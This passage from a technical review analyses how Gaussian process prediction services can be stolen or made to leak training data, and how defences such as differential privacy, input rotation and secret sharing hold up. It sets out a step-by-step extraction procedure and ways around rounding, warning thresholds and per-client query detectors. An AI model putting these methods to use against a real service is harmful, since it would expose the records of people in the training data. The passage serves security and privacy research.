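This test lets the attacker search for one training input at a time. With n training inputs of d features each, each search has d unknowns instead of nd. Counting equations suggests that a little over n + d queries in one batch are enough, or about 3,600 for 500 CIFAR-10 photos. That batch returns millions of covariances, so the attack uses a lot of data even though it needs few queries. Searching for zeros of a function of 3,072 pixel values may also be difficult in practice.

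A theorem about a related model supports this approach. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) studied models that pass each input through p fixed random functions, called features, and learn one weight for each. The weighted sums of the n training inputs' feature vectors form a subspace. They proved that if p is much larger than nd, where d is the input dimension, any n inputs whose feature vectors span this subspace must all be close to training inputs. For n = 2 only, they also proved that every training input is close to one of these inputs.

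An attacker who has only the learned weights knows a single point in this subspace. Iurada and colleagues searched for inputs whose features could produce these weights, and tested the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 photos of frogs and trucks. The model fitted its labels perfectly once p exceeded 100, but the attack succeeded only once p reached the order of nd, which is 307,200. With p ten times nd, it recovered all 100 images. A GP service that returns joint covariances reveals more, because D gives the attacker the corresponding subspace itself, as seen at the queried inputs. An RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so it is well above the threshold.

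The theorem needs a condition that rules out linear models, because sums of their training inputs would also pass the test. Some nonlinear models leave a smaller ambiguity. In experiments with a common type of feature, the attack sometimes returned the negative of a training image, with light and dark reversed. An RBF kernel doesn't have this problem, because an input and its negative give different kernel curves.

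### What limits input recovery

The number of features affects both the number of queries needed and the difficulty of the search. Barzilai and colleagues attacked models trained on only 500 images, whereas a GP may have thousands of training records. Their theorem also assumes that the attacker draws queries from a continuous distribution, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a service that accepts only yes-or-no features. But an attacker who knows that every feature is 0 or 1 can correct small errors by rounding, for example from 0.08 and 0.91 to the correct values of 0 and 1.

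A high noise variance makes the weights small, and rounding can easily hide small weights. With the labels of the running example and a noise variance of 10, the weights shrink from 2 and −1 to 0.145 and 0.002. The record at input 1 then changes the mean by at most 0.002, so rounding to two decimals almost completely hides it. Random errors in the answers have a similar effect, but an attacker can average them out if the service adds new noise to each answer.

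A long lengthscale makes the kernel curves of neighbouring records almost identical. Suppose the training inputs are still 0 and 1 and the weights 2 and −1, but the lengthscale is 10. If the attacker queries at −10, 0, 10 and 20 and the predictions are rounded to two decimals, Prony's method returns one input at −0.99. The other root of the polynomial is negative, so it doesn't correspond to any input. The copy may still predict well, because many different pairs of inputs, with suitable weights, give nearly the same predictions.

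A very short lengthscale also protects inputs that the attacker has never seen, although it makes membership inference easier. Membership inference starts from a candidate record, so the attacker knows where to look for its effect. Without a candidate, the attacker has to find that effect by chance. With a lengthscale of 0.1, the kernel value at a distance of 0.5 is only 0.000004, so a query halfway between the two training inputs reveals almost nothing about either. Barzilai and colleagues found the same pattern with the Laplace kernel, where reconstructions were best at intermediate widths and worse at narrower or wider ones. They note that extreme widths are less useful for prediction, so owners are unlikely to choose them.

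Finally, the attacker recovers the inputs in the form the kernel receives, which may differ from the form the owner recorded. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish between services that accept features directly and services that compute them from raw data such as text. In the second case, the attacker can't choose the features freely, and different raw inputs can give the same features. If the model represents a document by how often each word occurs, even a perfect attack recovers only the word counts, not the word order. In a medical record, however, the features may be the sensitive measurements themselves, and the attacker needs only their names and units to interpret them.

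## Putting the steps together, compared with training a substitute

Recovering the inputs is the hardest part of copying a GP, but an attacker also needs the kernel, the hyperparameters and the labels. Most attacks on these parts assume that the attacker already has some of the others. Grosse and colleagues define stealing as reverse engineering combined with membership inference, but they never ran the two in sequence. The procedure below follows from the standard equations and is not a published attack.

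### The full procedure

The target is a GP regression service that returns means and variances.

1. The attacker identifies the kernel family from queries far from the data. This requires only a rough idea of where the data lie and which inputs the service accepts.
2. They estimate the lengthscale and the signal variance, again from distant queries. This requires the kernel family, because the same fall in a covariance implies a different lengthscale under each kernel.
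3. They find the training inputs, either by testing candidate records or by computing the inputs from the answers. Both need the kernel and the lengthscale.
4. They estimate the noise variance from a predictive variance near the data. This requires the training inputs, because the variance also depends on how many records are nearby.
5. They compute the weights from the means, and the labels from the weights and the noise variance.
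6. They compare the copy with the target on fresh queries.
7. They adjust all the estimates together until the copy reproduces every answer.

The attacker therefore recovers the hyperparameters in more than one step. The lengthscale has to come before the inputs, and the noise variance usually comes after them. A classifier with a logistic link has no noise variance, so the attacker skips the fourth step but needs the latent mean.

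In the third step, testing candidates is much easier than computing inputs, but it completes the theft only if the candidate pool contains the whole training set. If it does, an attacker who knows the kernel can test the whole pool at once by querying the mean at every candidate and solving linear equations for the weights. Candidates that were not in the training data get a weight of zero. In the running example, a pool of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives weights of 2, 0 and −1.

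If the pool contains only 0 and 0.5, the equations still have a solution, with weights of 2.78 and −1.57. The copy then matches the service at both candidates, but it predicts −0.134 at input 2, where the service returns −0.336. The fresh queries in the sixth step reveal that the pool is incomplete, but they don't identify the missing record.

Generic membership inference recovers the training set less accurately. Suppose the pool has 500 members and 500 non-members, and the attack classifies 80% of each group correctly. The attacker keeps 400 real training records and 100 false ones, and discards the other 100 real ones. That would be a serious privacy breach, but a model rebuilt from the kept records would not be an exact copy.

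The last step is a search over all the unknowns. With n records of d features, these are nd feature values, n labels and three hyperparameters, or 392,503 numbers for 500 images of 784 pixels. A search that starts from random values can settle on a wrong answer. The earlier steps provide a better starting point, even when they are inaccurate.

### How errors spread

Suppose the attacker knows the training inputs 0 and 1, queries the means there, and computes the weights and labels. The table shows what one mistake in an earlier step does to the result:

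| Mistake | Computed labels | Mean at 0.5 | Mean at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.593, 0.113 | 0.882 | −0.336 |
| Noise variance 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 1.793, 0.013 | 0.882 | −0.336 |
| Lengthscale 1.08 instead of 1 | 1.611, 0.092 | 0.874 | −0.394 |
| Exponential kernel instead of RBF | 1.593, 0.113 | 0.779 | 0.129 |

The third row uses an error of 8%, the same size as in the long-lengthscale estimates that Grosse and colleagues list. The mean is off by only 1% at 0.5 but by 17% at 2. The attacker computed the weights so that the copy would match the target at 0 and 1, which keeps it close to the target between those inputs but not further out. An attacker who checks the copy only between the training inputs could easily miss the error.

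The wrong kernel does more damage and can be harder to notice. Both kernels have the same value at a distance of 1, so the copy gets the right weights and labels, and it matches the target at both training inputs. But its prediction at input 2 has the wrong sign. A wrong noise variance doesn't affect the mean, so the attacker can detect it only from the variance.

When the inputs are known, a wrong lengthscale is easy to correct. At input 2, the copy predicts −0.394 with a lengthscale of 1.08 and −0.365 with 1.04. Extrapolating linearly from these two results to the service's prediction of −0.336 gives a lengthscale of 0.998.

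When the inputs are unknown, the same 8% error is far more harmful. Prony's method recovered both inputs exactly from four means only because the lengthscale was correct. If the attacker assumes a lengthscale of 0.92, the same four means give inputs of −0.18 and 1.39. If the attacker assumes 1.08, the polynomial has no real roots, so no pair of training inputs fits the means.

Testing a candidate pool is also sensitive to the lengthscale. With a lengthscale of 1.08, the pool of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets weights of 1.97, 0.38 and −1.41, so the non-member at 0.5 looks like a training record. Rounding the means to three decimals does much less harm here, giving the non-member a weight of −0.007 when the lengthscale is correct.

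### Does either leak give away the other?

The trade-off that Grosse and colleagues use to summarise their experiments, in which a short lengthscale exposes the data and a long one exposes the lengthscale itself, doesn't hold on every data set they tested. On the Hidost malware data, the long lengthscale exposed both, since membership inference worked and an attacker with half the training data could find the approximate lengthscale. On the house-number digits, membership inference succeeded at both lengthscales, and on Spam it failed at both.

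Grosse and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in the preprint than in the published version. They wrote of the training data and the parameters that "either can be used to retrieve the other", so a GP leaks both after few queries. A summary table describes stealing a GP as analytically hard, but easier once membership inference or lengthscale estimation has succeeded. The argument relied on the linear equations for the training data. The published version drops both the equations and the claim, and its abstract states only that the setting that protects the data exposes the hyperparameters.

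An attacker who has all the training data can recover the lengthscale from it, as the experiments with identical training sets showed. But membership inference normally yields only part of the data, which is not always enough. On the house-number digits with a short lengthscale, membership inference succeeded, but an attacker with half the training data could not find the lengthscale.

An attacker could in principle use the lengthscale to recover the training data, because the exact mean determines the inputs once the kernel is known. But long lengthscales, which are easier to estimate, make the curves of neighbouring records almost indistinguishable. The attacker would also need a more accurate estimate than the experiments produced, since an 8% error is enough to ruin input recovery in the running example.

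Whether a lengthscale is long depends on the distances between records. Two 784-pixel images with brightness from 0 to 1 can be up to 28 apart, so a lengthscale of 8 may still leave the curves of different digits distinct. If so, knowing the lengthscale would help an attacker considerably.

Neural networks show a similar trade-off. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) attacked 20 image classifiers, one for each combination of five network designs and four data sets. They stole each model by training a substitute, and measured success by how often the substitute agreed with the target. Membership inference was more successful on models that were harder to steal, with a correlation of −0.821 between the success of the two attacks. For one network design, agreement was 92.7% on simple pictures of clothing and 52.4% on varied photographs.

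Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting. An overfitted network is more confident on its training records, which helps membership inference, but it has also memorised details that a thief without those records can't reproduce. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between the four data sets. Following the same kinds of network through training gives better evidence. Between 10 and 100 passes over the data, membership inference became more accurate and stealing became less effective.

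Giving the attacker 70% of the network's training data did not improve the substitute, and sometimes made it worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network's predictions on those records were too confident to be informative. The lack of improvement would probably not carry over to GPs. An exact copy of a GP includes its training records, so having 70% of them would help the attacker greatly.

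### Training a substitute instead

An attacker who only wants predictions can skip most of the procedure and train a substitute on the service's answers. *Model Privacy* (2025) describes such an attack as a query strategy combined with a learning algorithm, with the queries sent either in one batch or in sequence. In *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the attacker also tests the substitute on answers held back from training and chooses further queries where the substitute is uncertain.

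*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* identifies two difficulties in training a substitute: choosing its architecture and gathering data efficiently. Both are minor for a GP with a smooth mean and few features. The mean is a sum of kernel curves, so it usually changes little over distances much shorter than the lengthscale. Queries about half a lengthscale apart determine it closely, and a substitute with a different smooth kernel can still fit the predictions.

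For example, suppose the attacker queries the running example at seven inputs from −1 to 2, half a unit apart. They fit a GP without noise, because the service gives the same answer every time, and wrongly set the lengthscale to 1.5:

| Input | Target's mean | Substitute's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.184 | 1.183 |
| 1.75 | −0.322 | −0.321 |
| 3 | −0.113 | −0.274 |

Within the queried region, the substitute is almost as good as the original, even though its lengthscale is 50% too long. One unit outside the region, its prediction has the right sign but is about 2.4 times the target's, because the attacker has no answers there to correct for the wrong lengthscale. With the correct lengthscale, the substitute would be exact everywhere, but only because the seven queries happen to include both training inputs.

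The posterior variance of a GP substitute measures how uncertain it is at each input. In regression, this variance doesn't depend on the answers to the queries, so an attacker who has settled on a kernel and hyperparameters can plan every query in advance. Choosing queries one at a time helps only if the attacker uses the answers to revise the kernel or hyperparameters. It helps much more with classifiers, because the most useful queries lie near the boundary between the classes, and the attacker has to find that boundary first.

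The number of queries needed to train a substitute depends more on the number of features than on the number of training records. A grid with seven values per feature takes 49 queries for two features and 16,807 for five. A long lengthscale reduces the number of values needed per feature. If a model has four features that each run from 0 to 1 and its lengthscale is 2, a grid spaced half a lengthscale apart has only two values per feature, or 16 queries. An attacker can imitate such a GP with few queries even if it has thousands of training records, though those records would be hard to recover. With many features, a full grid is impossible, so the attacker needs realistic inputs to concentrate the queries where they matter.

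The substitute contains none of the owner's records or labels. Its variance is also wrong, because it is low where the attacker sent queries instead of where the owner had data. At input 2, the target's variance is 0.614, but that of the substitute above is zero. In a medical application, the substitute would report no uncertainty about a kind of patient that was rare in the original model's training data. If the service returns variances, the attacker can train a second model to imitate them, but neither model would respond correctly to new training data.

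A substitute is sufficient for some purposes. In a different part of their study, Grosse and colleagues trained a substitute GP classifier to construct inputs that the target would misclassify. They report how often the target misclassified these inputs, but not how closely the substitute's predictions matched the target's.

### Measured attacks on support vector models

The best measurements of this approach for kernel models come from support vector machines. Like a GP classifier, a support vector machine computes a weighted sum of kernel values, plus a constant, and the sign of the result gives the class. Training makes many of the weights exactly zero, and the training records with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

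Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, studied services that return only class labels. They point out that a model thief has the same problem as an active learner, a program that chooses which examples to have labelled so that it needs fewer of them. The service replaces the human labeller, and it will usually label any input, even one that doesn't resemble a real record.

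The reduction in queries is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose the service in the running example returned only the sign of the mean, which is positive below 1.193 and negative above. An attacker who knows that the sign changes somewhere between 1 and 2 can halve the interval with each query and locate the change to within 0.001 after ten queries. With random queries, the number needed grows in proportion to the required precision, so the attacker would need on the order of 1,000. The location of the change is enough to copy the classifier to that precision, but it doesn't identify the training records, because many different pairs would produce the same value.

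With several features and a curved boundary, Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from random queries and train a local support vector machine on the labels. They then generate random points, query the one closest to the local model's boundary, retrain, and repeat. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier spent many queries searching for the target's boundary. The new method uses the local model to choose points, which costs nothing. The table compares the two methods:

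| Data set | Queries, earlier method | Test accuracy | Queries, new method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast Cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

On three of the four data sets, the new method makes about three to five times as many errors, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable. They did not compare the methods at equal numbers of queries, so it is unclear how many queries the new method would save if the thief wanted 99% accuracy. The most striking result is on Adult, a set of census records, where the copy was 98.2% accurate after 48 queries, which suggests that the target's boundary was very simple. Accuracy there probably means agreement with the target, because a decision tree in the same study predicted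 the true labels only 81.2% of the time.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a price of $0.0001 per query for Amazon's service, so even the most expensive of these attacks costs about $1.13. They assume, however, that the attacker knows the kernel's hyperparameters. Otherwise, the attacker has to train substitutes with many values and keep the best, which takes more computation. An attacker could use almost the same method on a GP classifier that returns only labels, replacing the distance from the boundary with the substitute's latent mean. No published experiment has measured how well this works.

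GP regression is closer to support vector regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of kernel values. In *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019) attacked a service that uses such a model to locate people indoors. With 854 queries, they extracted a copy they describe as highly accurate. They estimate that this would cost $0.09 on Amazon's platform and take seven minutes over the internet. The service used encryption to keep the model and the users' data private, but this didn't stop the attack because it needs only the answers every user receives.

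Oliynyk and colleagues note that Reith and colleagues solved equations for the exact parameters when the kernel was linear or quadratic. With these kernels, the prediction is a polynomial with a limited number of coefficients, and so is a GP's mean. For the robot arm data, which has 21 features, a quadratic polynomial has 253 coefficients, so if the GP used a quadratic kernel, 253 well-chosen queries would be enough to copy its mean exactly. But the attacker would learn almost nothing about the 44,484 training cases. An RBF kernel has no such finite list of coefficients, so the attacker has to train a substitute or recover the training inputs.

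### What each approach costs

The number of queries needed for an exact copy grows with the number of training records. The theorem by Barzilai and colleagues requires slightly more than one query per unknown, but they expect about n(d + C)/C queries to be enough in practice for a model with C outputs. For 500 CIFAR-10 photos and ten outputs, that is about 154,000 queries, compared with the 500,000 they used. Compressing the images to fewer dimensions before the search cut the number of queries by about the same factor as the number of dimensions, and the reconstructions were about as good.

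The number of queries needed to train a substitute depends on the shape of the function and the accuracy the attacker wants. In the experiments on support vector machines, it ranged from 48 to more than 11,000. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys upper bounds on the queries needed to copy a linear classifier exactly when the service also returns counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. These bounds don't apply to a GP with an RBF kernel, because its decision boundary can curve.

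An attacker can train a substitute, use it immediately, and search for the training records later. The reconstruction attack by Barzilai and colleagues uses only pairs of queries and answers, which the attacker already collects to train the substitute. An attacker who keeps enough of these pairs can search for the records even after the owner has shut down the service.

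## Defences and what each one protects

A defence has to act before the service sends an answer, because the owner can't recall it afterwards. A defence may protect the hyperparameters, the training data, or the model's behaviour, meaning the predictions that a copy would imitate. Few defences protect more than one of these.

### Returning less

A regression service that returns means but no variances hides the noise variance, the signal variance and the exact labels. An attacker can still copy the model's behaviour and recover the lengthscale and the training inputs. Withholding only the joint covariances affects users less, because few need them, and it blocks the attack that uses these covariances to find training inputs one at a time.

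Withholding variances hurts users, because they no longer learn when a prediction is unreliable. An owner might instead attach a warning to uncertain predictions, but this still reveals variances. Suppose the service in the running example warns users whenever the variance exceeds 0.5. An attacker who halves the interval between 1 and 2 ten times finds that the warning starts at about 1.844, so the variance there is 0.5.

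Rounding the predictions has the same weakness. It makes the recovered inputs and labels less accurate, and an honest user loses very little. But suppose the service rounds to two decimals and returns 0.89 at input 0.495 and 0.88 at 0.5. With ten more queries between these inputs, an attacker can find that the answer switches at 0.4981, where the true mean must be 0.885 to about five decimals. Both tricks follow from the standard equations, though neither is a published attack. An owner whose users don't need fine distinctions between inputs can block both by rounding the inputs as well.

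Returning only class labels hides the size of a classifier's weights but doesn't stop an attacker from copying its behaviour. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on neural networks in which class labels were enough to train an accurate substitute. Adding the probabilities mainly helped attackers who wanted to use the substitute to construct inputs that the original would misclassify.

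### Choosing a longer lengthscale or a sparse GP

An owner can also choose a model that leaks less. In the experiments by Grosse and colleagues, a long lengthscale protected against membership inference on some tasks but made the lengthscale itself easier to estimate. The classifier with the long lengthscale was less accurate on two of the eight tasks, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and more accurate on four. But Grosse and colleagues had picked pairs of lengthscales with similar accuracy, so an owner who uses an even longer lengthscale may lose more accuracy.

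The lengthscale also affects how easily an attacker can fool the classifier with slightly altered inputs. Grosse and colleagues constructed such inputs on other models, including neural networks, and tested them on GP classifiers. Classifiers with a short lengthscale generally classified more of them correctly, especially when the attack could change every feature by more than 0.01. Classifiers with a long lengthscale did better against attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. An owner who increases the lengthscale to hide the training data also changes which of these attacks succeed.

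A sparse GP mostly made membership inference harder, but its protection depends on where the inducing points lie. In *Differentially Private Regression and Classification with Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2019), Smith, Álvarez and Lawrence point out that the standard way of placing them often gives a single outlier its own inducing point. The model may then contain a near copy of the record that most needs protection.

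Hyperparameters are no safer in a sparse GP, because its predictions far from the inducing points still return to the prior. The model's behaviour may even be easier to copy, because there are fewer unknowns to recover. The mean of a sparse GP is a weighted sum of kernel values at the inducing points, so the uniqueness theorem for kernel models applies to it, with inducing points in place of training records. For a model with 10 features, replacing 500 training records with 50 inducing points reduces the number of unknowns from 5,500 to 550.

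### Limiting and screening queries

A service can refuse inputs that no real user would send. This blocks many queries far from the data and barely affects honest users. It fails if the lengthscale is short enough to leave empty regions inside the permitted range. It also does little against an attacker who fits the whole model to ordinary queries.

A cap on the number of queries works much better against some attacks than others. The published attack that reconstructed 500 photos used 500,000 queries, so a cap of 1,000 per customer would have made it impractical. The same cap would not have stopped the attack that copied a support vector machine for census records with 48 queries, or one that recovers two single-feature training inputs from four posterior means.

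PRADA analyses the distribution of each client's successive queries, rather than their number, and raises an alarm when this deviates from a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues report that it detected every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms, and describe it as the first generic technique for detecting model extraction. They tested it on neural networks, against attacks that send artificial inputs. One attack starts from random points and searches for the decision boundary, and another repeatedly shifts real samples by a fixed step.

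Juuti and colleagues wrote that extraction attacks worked without a large set of natural samples, which was true at the time but no longer is. The attack that reconstructed training photos from kernel models used a large collection of ordinary images, and a stream of such images may look like normal use. Splitting the queries between accounts also weakens any test that examines one client at a time, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 used about 24,000 accounts. Some attacks on a GP need only a few queries, which is too few to show a pattern.

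### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a service releases. Take two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Differential privacy also limits membership inference. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, an attacker who flags 1% of non-members as members can identify at most e^1 × 1% + 1% ≈ 3.7% of members. With ε = 9, e^ε is about 8,100, and the definition gives no useful limit at that error rate.

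*Differentially Private Regression with Gaussian Processes* (Smith, Álvarez and colleagues, 2016) protects the labels and treats the inputs as public. The motivating example is a census in which everyone may know where the houses are, but not the residents' income or religion. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels, so the method releases it unchanged and adds noise only to the mean.

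One defence adds a random function drawn from the GP prior, scaled up enough to hide the effect of any one label. In a test on the heights and ages of 287 !Kung San women, with the heights private and limited to a range of 100 cm, the noise overwhelmed the predictions even with ε at 50 or more, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. The method adds more noise than it needs because a function drawn from the prior can shift many predictions together in ways that changing a single label cannot.

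Smith and colleagues therefore developed a second method, called cloaking, which requires the owner to know the query inputs in advance. The owner computes how far each label can move each prediction and chooses the smallest noise distribution that masks all these movements. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the root mean square error in predicted height rose from 6.8 to 12.2 cm. In a separate test, choosing the hyperparameters privately as well raised the error from 14.3 to 17.4 cm.

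For a single query, the formula for cloaking sets the standard deviation of the noise to

√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε × (largest change in the prediction that one label can cause)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 3.26. In the running example, if changing one label by up to 2 could move the mean at 0.5 by up to 1.03, the noise would have a standard deviation of 3.4, much larger than the true mean of 0.882. If the owner had instead measured input 0.5 a hundred times, one label could move the mean by only 0.02, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.065. Predictions therefore stay accurate where there are many records and become very noisy near isolated ones. Smith and colleagues saw this pattern on a map of London property prices.

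A longer lengthscale also reduces the noise, because each prediction then averages over more records. Smith and colleagues predicted the duration of bicycle trips in New York from 4,900 training journeys, with durations capped at 2,000 seconds. The table shows the typical error in seconds:

| Lengthscale (degrees) | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 314 | 478 | 854 | 1,868 |
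| 0.125 | 402 | 437 | 476 | 758 |
| 0.781 | 490 | 493 | 498 | 525 |

The best lengthscale is the shortest one without privacy and the longest one at ε = 0.2. Strong privacy for the labels therefore pushes the owner towards long lengthscales, which are easier for an outsider to estimate. The method does not protect secret inputs at all, because the unperturbed variances and covariances reveal them.

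In 2019, Smith, Álvarez and Lawrence reduced the noise by using inducing points, which make the predictions less dependent on outliers, and extended the approach to classification. *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Regression via Meta-Learning* (2024) improves the privacy analysis behind the first method. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the tighter standard analysis lowers the factor of 3.26 to about 1.88, so the same guarantee needs 42% less noise.

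#### Protecting the inputs as well

Honkela and Melkas (2021), in *Gaussian Processes with Differential Privacy*, protect both inputs and labels. They use a sparse GP whose inducing points don't depend on the private data. The fitted model then depends on the training records only through two sums. The first adds up each record's kernel values at the inducing points, multiplied by its label. The second adds up the products of pairs of those kernel values. If the kernel and the labels are bounded, one record can change the sums only by a limited amount, and Honkela and Melkas add enough Gaussian noise to the sums to hide that change. The noise doesn't grow with the number of records, so it matters less in a large data set.

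In a test on data from 5,189 Pakistani girls, the method predicted height from age and weight using nine inducing points. It was more accurate than a differentially private neural network at low values of ε but less accurate at high values. Training took 0.11 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the network. The method increases the model's predictive uncertainty to account for the privacy noise, but in simulations this uncertainty was often still too low.

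Choosing hyperparameters was harder. With 2,048 simulated records and only nine combinations of noise level and lengthscale to choose from, Honkela and Melkas needed ε = 3 to get any sensible result, and the estimates of the noise level kept improving up to ε = 30. An owner can avoid this privacy loss by choosing the hyperparameters from public data.

Functions sampled from a GP's posterior are random, and *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* shows that this randomness can protect both inputs and labels without added noise. Small values of ε require a high ratio of noise variance to signal variance, which strongly smooths the predictions. The study measured the loss of accuracy by using 100 records to estimate the region where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. Accuracy was the area of overlap between the true and estimated regions, divided by the area of their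 union.

Keeping ε below 9 reduced this accuracy from 0.949 to 0.841 when the noise in the data was weak, and from 0.871 to 0.797 when the noise was as strong as the signal. The model's own loss rose by 116% in the first case and 12% in the second. Noisy data already require a smooth model, so the privacy limit does less harm. The gap between the private and non-private models also narrows with more data. With equal noise and signal, it halved from about 8% to 4% when the number of records rose from 100 to 400.

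An ε of 9 is too high to guarantee much protection against membership inference, although the attack tested in the study did little better than guessing when ε was in single digits. For data with many features, such as images, an ε in the thousands can still guarantee protection against reconstruction, because the chance of guessing a whole image is so small that it remains negligible even when multiplied by e^1000. The guarantee weakens with each additional function the service releases, and it assumes that the hyperparameters are public.

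### Copying a private model

Differential privacy protects information specific to a single record. It does not limit what an attacker can learn about the function that all the records determine together, which is all they need to copy the model's behaviour. Further processing of a differentially private output reveals nothing more about any record, so an attacker can steal the model by training a substitute on the released predictions without weakening anyone's privacy.

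Under Honkela and Melkas's method, the owner publishes everything needed to copy the model, so an attacker has no need to steal it. If a service instead keeps the model behind an interface, the attacker copies the noisy function, which is as accurate as what paying customers receive. More data makes theft more attractive, because the noise shrinks and the noisy function gets closer to the true one.

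The owner can protect the model's behaviour itself only by making its predictions less accurate. Tuo and Bhattacharya propose this for owners unwilling to share an accurate model in *Privacy-aware Gaussian Process Regression* (2023). They add artificial noise to the data until the predictive variance reaches a chosen level, and compute the best noise covariance by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. In the running example, adding noise with a variance of 0.37 to both labels would raise the posterior variance at 0.5 from 0.087 to 0.25. A thief can then copy only the degraded model, but honest users also receive worse predictions.

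### Rotating the inputs

*A Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression Framework Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Islam, Akhi and Nakachi, 2025) proposes a defence in which the owner multiplies every training input by a secret random unitary matrix and sends the results to a server. For real-valued data, this amounts to a rotation or reflection, and the defence adds no noise. Authorised users apply the same matrix to their queries.

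Islam and colleagues used the diabetes data, with 353 training records and 89 test records. They compared predictions for test records that were also in the training data with predictions for records that were not:

| Model | Error, in training data | Error, not in training data | Variance, in training data | Variance, not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 64.3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 585 |
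| Differentially private GP | 45.7 | 50.3 | 342 | 346 |
| Rotation, same key for queries | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 64.3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 585 |
| Rotation, different key for queries | 102.6 | 87.1 | 838 | 851 |
| Rotation of training data only | 114.0 | 103.7 | 844 | 827 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that rotation greatly reduces the effectiveness of membership inference, but they report no success rate for any attack. In their results, rotation has no effect when the queries and the training data are rotated with the same key. This is because rotation preserves the distance between any two inputs, and an RBF kernel depends only on that distance. Suppose a GP has training inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a quarter turn moves them to (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the service also turns the query (0.5, 0) into (0, 0.5), both distances are still 0.5 and the prediction is unchanged. If the service rotates an attacker's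 queries, the attacker therefore sees the same outputs as from the unprotected model, and every attack on it still works. Islam and colleagues acknowledge a "moderate vulnerability" in this setting.

If the keys differ, the predictions are useless to honest users too. The method therefore works like a password, stopping outsiders but not customers who have the key. Even so, outsiders can still attack the service as a GP with unknown, rotated inputs. The rotation changes neither the hyperparameters nor each record's distance from the origin, so they can compare that distance with a candidate record's. The diabetes data have ten features, so outsiders who can match ten suitable records with their rotated versions can solve for the whole key. These attacks follow from the standard equations and are unpublished. With one feature, as in the running example, a real-valued key can only leave the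 inputs unchanged or reverse their signs.

The ordinary GP is also a poor baseline. It reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, which makes membership obvious and implies that its noise variance is close to zero. The differentially private model nearly closed the gap between training records and unseen records, and it had lower error on unseen records than the ordinary GP. The results therefore don't support the claim by Islam and colleagues that rotation offers comparable or stronger privacy with fewer drawbacks.

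### Encrypted and secret-shared predictions

Rotation hides the raw features from the server, but the server still sees the labels and all the distances between points. Cryptography can hide much more. In *Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression*, Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp (2020) use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. They encrypt only the sensitive steps, because a GP is poorly suited to running entirely under encryption. One party can then get predictions from another party's model without either seeing the other's data.

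*Practical Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression via Secret Sharing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the decryption steps in this approach may put privacy at risk. Its method instead splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends them to separate servers. For example, if the arithmetic wraps around at 32, the number 5 can be split into 6 and 31, which add up to 37, or 5 after wrapping. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. The servers compute shares of the prediction, and only the recipient adds them together.

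The predictions nearly match those of an ordinary GP. With 300 training records from the diabetes data and an RBF kernel, the means differed by 0.0058% on average and the variances by 0.085%. Training and 142 predictions took 97 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for the ordinary GP. Inverting the kernel matrix takes 22n − 6 rounds of communication for n records, or 6,594 rounds for 300 records. Luo and colleagues used a local network with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per round, which is plausible over the internet, the delays alone would add up to five and a half minutes.

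The training data are safe only if the two servers don't pool their shares. Both servers know the hyperparameters. The protocol for computing exponentials can also leak a little information about its inputs. In one setting that Luo and colleagues analyse, the masked value the servers exchange has a one-in-eight chance of narrowing the range of possible inputs.

Luo and colleagues compare their secret-sharing method with the differentially private GP of Smith and colleagues, whose predictions were off by 18.6% on average with 80 records and ε = 1. Secret sharing protects the data from the servers, while differential privacy protects the labels from whoever receives the predictions. Luo and colleagues call the comparison fair because both methods preserve privacy, but someone who receives almost exact predictions can still use them to attack the model. In the running example, an error of 0.0058%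 in each of the four posterior means used for Prony's method would shift the recovered training inputs by less than 0.001.
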